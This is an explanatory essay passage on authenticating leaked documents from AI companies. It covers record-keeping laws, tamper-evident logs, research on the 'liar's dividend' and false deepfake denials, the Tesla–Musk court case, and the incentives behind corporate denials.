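The main rules for developers of the most advanced models require them to keep some records, but not in a tamper-evident log. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, goes furthest. According to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories promise to keep detailed descriptions of their safety evaluations, including the results, for at least 10 years after a model's release, and records of serious incidents for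 at least five years. The code's stated reason is that relevant information may otherwise be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of an incident.

The code has gaps that matter for leaks. The 10 years run from a model's release, so it is unclear how long a company must keep the results for a model it never releases. Companies must also keep track of key safety decisions, but they don't have to gather that information in one place until the EU's AI Office asks. By then it could be hard to tell what staff wrote at the time from what they added later.

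California's SB 53 requires much less. If a developer blacks out part of a safety document it has to publish, it must keep the full version for five years, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law doesn't require developers to keep every test result.

New York nearly went further with the State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to keep those records until five years after a model's use ended. The governor signed that version in December 2025, but on 27 March 2026 signed amendments that replaced it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The new text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education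 (RAISE) Act*, takes effect in January 2027 and has only California's five-year rule for blacked-out information.

Both states do require large developers to send officials a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A summary is much less useful than a report, but the company can't quietly revise a copy that a state office already holds. The states could ask for the root of a log with each summary at almost no extra cost.

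### Would a company agree to this?

A company would benefit mainly by being able to refute forgeries. Its refutations would be more convincing the more complete people believed the log to be. Suppose 10% of genuine leaked reports don't match the log, because the company left them out or the source's copy had changed, and forged reports never match. A failed match is then 10 times as likely for a forgery as for a genuine report. If the company were known to leave out half of its embarrassing results, a failed match would be at most twice as likely for a forgery, and the company's denials would convince few people. A company that wants to be believed about forgeries therefore has a reason to log its bad results too.

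Companies have an obvious reason to object, because the log would also authenticate real leaks. Executives could no longer stay vague about a damaging document, and people suing the company would have better evidence. Companies also have more legitimate objections. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) predicts that developers will resist sharing test logs because of trade secrets, users' privacy and the risk that test questions will end up in training data. It recommends removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Depositing hashes avoids most of these problems until there is a dispute, when the company may have to show someone the report itself.

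Companies may also be reluctant to give up control. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use private information. A log kept with a regulator would weaken that influence, because the company could no longer choose afterwards which version of a result to present as the original. Refusing to keep such a log is only weak evidence that a company has something to hide, since an honest company might also fear hackers and lawsuits.

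A company that did agree could make its promise enforceable by writing the log into its safety framework. California already requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, and New York will from January 2027. If the company later stopped keeping the log, either state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

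## What happens when a genuine leak is called a fake?

If nobody outside a company holds a log of its reports, the company can call a genuine report a forgery and leave the insider to prove otherwise. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, in *Deep Fakes* (2019), named this kind of advantage the liar's dividend. They argued that deepfakes do harm even when they fool nobody, because people who learn how easily anyone can forge audio and video begin to doubt genuine recordings too. A guilty person can exploit that doubt by calling real evidence fake. Warning the public about forgeries may therefore make this lie more effective.

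A listener should avoid counting the same doubt twice. In the earlier example, the ease of forgery had already cut the incident report's likelihood ratio from 50 to 2. If the company then points out that AI can write such reports in minutes, the reporter has learned nothing new and should leave the ratio at 2.

### Five experiments on false denials

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether false denials work. They ran five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant was presented with a real scandal in which one of four former politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some watched a video of about ten seconds, and others read text based on a transcript.

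In four of the experiments, some participants then read a false rebuttal that the researchers wrote for the politician. One version appealed to general uncertainty about what is true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents. The other participants saw no reply. Everyone rated how willing they would be to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

Both rebuttals worked against text. The one about uncertainty raised support for the politician by an average of 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), and the one about opponents by 0.21. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read only the text said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read a rebuttal. Blaming opponents won some sympathy even from people in the other party.

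Video was much harder to deny. In the first experiment, neither rebuttal significantly helped a politician whom participants had watched on video. In a repeat in November 2022, just after the midterm elections, blaming opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations, but the rebuttal about uncertainty still had no clear effect. Schiff and colleagues suggest that the election had made people more partisan, or that more of them had heard of deepfakes. The comparison between text and video is also slightly unfair, because politicians in the video group had to claim that someone had made a deepfake, while those in the text group only had to say the story was false.

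The evidence that the rebuttals worked by changing what people believed is weaker. In the fifth experiment, 44% of participants who saw no rebuttal believed the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw one. Earlier experiments used a vaguer question and found no consistent effect on belief.

The liar's dividend may also depend less on AI than its name suggests. In the remaining experiment, with 2,996 people, alleging misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologising. It won 0.06 standard deviations more than a denial that didn't mention misinformation, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

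A leaked memo from an AI company resembles the text in these experiments more than the video, so insiders who leak one may be more vulnerable to false claims of forgery. But the experiments omitted most signs of which news organisation had reported each scandal, so participants had little besides the politician's word to judge by. Readers of a newspaper story can also consider who published it and how the reporters checked it. In one of the experiments, a fact-check that rejected the false rebuttal removed the politician's gain, which was only about 0.08 standard deviations.

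### Newer evidence about video

*Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) found a much larger benefit from denying a video. The researchers showed 182 people in Germany a genuine clip of one of two American politicians slurring their words, and asked them to imagine seeing it on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Some participants then read a false statement that the clip was a deepfake, and others read an apology. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the two politicians' leadership 4.39 and 4.07 after the deepfake claim, but about 3 after the apology.

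This result contradicts the earlier experiments less than it seems to. Every participant read either a deepfake claim or an apology, so the experiment can't show whether the claim helped the politicians or the apology hurt them. An apology for being drunk at work confirms the accusation. In Grohmann and colleagues' analysis, people's belief that someone had manipulated the clip accounts for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference, about a sixth. They also collected their data in early 2024, before today's video generators existed.

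The deepfake claim did create some doubt, and leaving the audience undecided is presumably enough for most liars. Participants rated whether the clip was technically manipulated, on a scale where 4 meant undecided. One politician's clip averaged 5.21 after the claim and 4.09 after the apology, while the other's averaged 4.12 and 3.32.

Some people reject genuine evidence before anyone denies it. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that participants often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes if the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. In January 2026 federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and days later a video appeared of an earlier encounter between him and federal agents. Poynter (2026) reported that many people on social media insisted the video was AI-generated.

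People can also reject a fake for poor reasons. In March 2024 an Israeli news presenter posted a recording in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, supposedly discussed an attack on civilians. Investigators found that AI had generated it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), an analysis of the replies, finds that only 10.3% raised the possibility of AI. People generally distrusted the post, but mostly because it conflicted with their politics. They would probably have rejected a genuine recording with the same content.

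People who doubt a recording may still be influenced by it. Hameleers and Marquart, in *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, found that accusing an authentic political speech of being misinformation made it less credible but did not change people's views on the policies it discussed. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) reports that most participants relied on a deepfake when judging whether someone was guilty, even after a warning that it was fake. The effect appeared even among people who believed the warning, though the way the researchers framed the task might explain part of it. A recording may therefore still do some damage to an executive who calls it fake, whether or not the executive is telling the truth.

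Text seems to damage reputations less than video does. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake scandals on 2,085 people and found that the videos seriously damaged politicians' reputations while the text-only versions did not. An insider who can offer only a typed memo probably has evidence that is less memorable and easier to deny.

### Tesla's argument about Elon Musk

Tesla's lawyers tried a cautious version of the deepfake defence in 2023. The family of Huang, a driver who had died in a Tesla, was suing the company for misleading him about its Autopilot software. Their lawyer produced a recording in which Elon Musk apparently said that two Tesla models "can drive autonomously with greater safety than a person". SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Musk had undoubtedly said this at a Tesla event.

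Tesla told the court that it could neither admit nor deny the authenticity of several statements attributed to Musk over nearly ten years because, it said, Musk was the subject of many deepfakes, like many public figures (Boing Boing, 2023). It did not say that any particular recording was fake. Tesla also objected to confirming a statement "untethered to its source" (quoted by Gizmodo). That objection would be fair for a quotation with no date or place, but much weaker for a speech at the company's own event.

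Judge Evette Pennypacker called Tesla's position "deeply troubling" and wrote that it would let famous people say whatever they liked in public and then avoid responsibility by suggesting that the recording might be a deepfake, according to Michigan Public (2023). She ordered Musk to testify under oath about which statements were his, though the order was still tentative and open to challenge when Above the Law (2023) described it. Tesla settled the case in April 2024, so no jury considered the argument.

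The same solution could work for a leaked recording of an AI executive. A judge could ask the executive "Did you say this?" without first finding out who made the recording. But someone has to bring a case in which the recording is relevant, and the executive can still say they don't remember.

Denials outside court have had mixed results. In 2017 Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, Michigan, called recordings of himself insulting women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes". Experts confirmed that the recordings were genuine. Fouts still won another term in 2019, though his denial may not have been the reason. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official at Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. Fukuda replied that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his because he only heard his own voice "through my own body", and he soon had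 to resign.

### Have technology companies called real leaks AI-generated?

There seems to be no well-documented case of a technology company calling a genuine leaked document AI-generated. Tesla came close, but its argument concerned recordings of public statements, and it refused to say whether they were genuine.

Companies have more often accepted that a document is real and disputed its importance. When a memo warning that Google was losing its lead in AI leaked in 2023, Google confirmed that it was authentic but called it one senior employee's opinion, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Leaked Google engineer memo warns that Big Tech could lose AI race* (2023). Robison (2024) reported on an internal message about a hiring pause at Salesforce. The company said it was "not freezing hiring in any departments" but did not dispute the message's authenticity. Meta and Anthropic responded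 similarly to the leaks of 2025 and 2026.

These examples may make companies look more honest than they are, because reporters mostly publish documents they have verified. If a company persuaded a reporter that a genuine memo was forged, the reporter would probably drop the story and nobody else would hear about it.

### Do recordings keep speakers honest?

Philosophers disagree about how much damage these denials could do. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that if people stop trusting recordings, they will have less reason to trust testimony too. Recordings sometimes prove a speaker wrong, as when President Nixon denied involvement in the Watergate cover-up for months, until a tape from June 1972 revealed him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Rini thinks recordings have a more important effect on people who never get caught, because knowing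 that a recording might exist gives them a reason to speak carefully and truthfully. That reason becomes weaker if speakers can dismiss any recording as a deepfake.

This argument depends on recordings being independent of the people who make them. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* explains that someone watching a video can notice things that the person filming missed, and doesn't normally have to rely on that person's word. Rini fears that deepfakes will end this independence. A recording would then be like a painting, only as reliable as its maker's reputation, and could no longer settle a dispute between two witnesses.

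Don Fallis is more concerned with what each recording can prove. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) quotes him saying that if fakes become cheap and easy to make, videos and photographs will be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". By Fallis's own definition of information, though, a recording would be worthless only if forgery were so common that false claims came with recordings as often as true claims did, and the recordings were equally convincing.

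Keith Harris, another philosopher, replied in 2021 that how convincing a video is has always depended partly on its source. People may reject a very realistic video from someone they distrust and accept a blurred one from someone they trust. Joshua Habgood-Coote's point about social norms supports a similar conclusion, since better fakes need not destroy trust in recordings if the norms for making and sharing recordings survive. In *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* (2022), Sorell also disputes Fallis's and Rini's conclusions and doubts that deepfakes are an especially good way to produce believable political lies.

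The Sudanese replies support Harris's description of how people judge recordings. But they also show that people can choose the wrong sources to trust, so the description is only partly reassuring.

Rini explains that people who testify have a reason to be honest and careful, because false testimony can earn them a reputation as liars or fools. An anonymous AI insider doesn't face that risk. If a recording is only as reliable as the person who supplies it, one posted online by an unknown account is very weak evidence.

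Harris and Habgood-Coote could reply that such a recording was never strong evidence. On their view, the insider should go to a reporter who can check the recording's origin and vouch for it with their reputation. This seems the best answer available, but it won't persuade everyone. Among participants who saw no rebuttal in Schiff and colleagues' experiments, only 23–33% said they trusted the media.

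Rini's argument seems stronger when applied to the executives an insider accuses. An executive who tells a public hearing that no model has ever escaped may worry less about a leaked recording if they can call it fake. But Rini limits the argument mainly to public events, because people don't expect most of their private conversations to be recorded. In a closed meeting at an AI company, an executive probably has more to fear from a court or regulator obtaining the company's own messages and minutes, which outsiders can't change even with better forgery tools.

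### What makes a false denial costly?

A company can be penalized for lying to a regulator, but a false statement to a newspaper often breaks no law unless it misleads investors or customers, or defames someone. A reporter it falsely accuses of forging a document might be able to sue, but an anonymous source would probably have to come forward first.

Investors can sometimes recover losses from a company that issues a false denial. In the late 1970s the American company Basic publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold before the merger was announced sued. In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that such denials could be unlawful if the talks would have mattered to a reasonable investor, which depends on how likely and how large the merger was. The court also treated "no comment" as silence, which is generally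 lawful unless the company has a duty to disclose. A listed AI company would therefore take a legal risk by falsely calling an important safety report fake, but could usually refuse to discuss it.

The wording of a denial matters too. Suppose a reporter thinks a leaked report is 50% likely to be genuine and asks the company about it. With invented numbers, three possible replies would have very different effects:

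| The company's reply | Chance of this reply if the report is forged | Chance if it is genuine | Probability that the report is genuine after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We can't verify this, and AI can fake anything" | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| "This report is fake" | 40% | 10% | 20% |
| "No such test took place", with records that an outsider can inspect | 40% | 1% | 2% |

The first reply should not change the reporter's mind at all. The third is convincing because a guilty company would have to forge its records and hope the outsider didn't notice. A specific denial without records is much weaker, as Microsoft's reported reversal over GPT-4 in India suggests.

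If the company had deposited a log of its reports with an outsider, a vague reply would become suspicious. An innocent company could use the log to refute the forgery, so perhaps only 2% of innocent companies would reply vaguely. If 20% of guilty companies still replied vaguely, a vague reply would raise the probability that the report was genuine from 50% to 91%.

A company also has to consider whether the truth will come out later. Suppose a false denial would save it $50 million in lost sales, but getting caught would cost it $500 million. Financially, the lie would be worthwhile if the chance of getting caught were below 10%.

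That chance depends heavily on how many people know the truth. If each employee who has read a memo has an independent 1% chance of exposing the lie, a company that falsely disowns a memo read by 400 people has about a 98% chance of getting caught. For a memo read by only four people, the chance is about 4%. If many employees had seen the documents leaked from Google, Meta and Salesforce, this may help explain why the companies did not dispute their authenticity. A safety report known only to a small team is therefore especially easy to deny, as well as especially dangerous to leak.

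Reporters can make a false denial riskier for a company by putting their specific claims to it without describing every document or recording that supports them. Fukuda denied the harassment before the reporter's recording became public, which made him hard to believe when he later said he wasn't sure the voice was his. Holding back a recording can also protect the source, at least for a while. If the reporter timestamped the recording when it arrived, the company can't plausibly claim that someone forged it in response to the denial.
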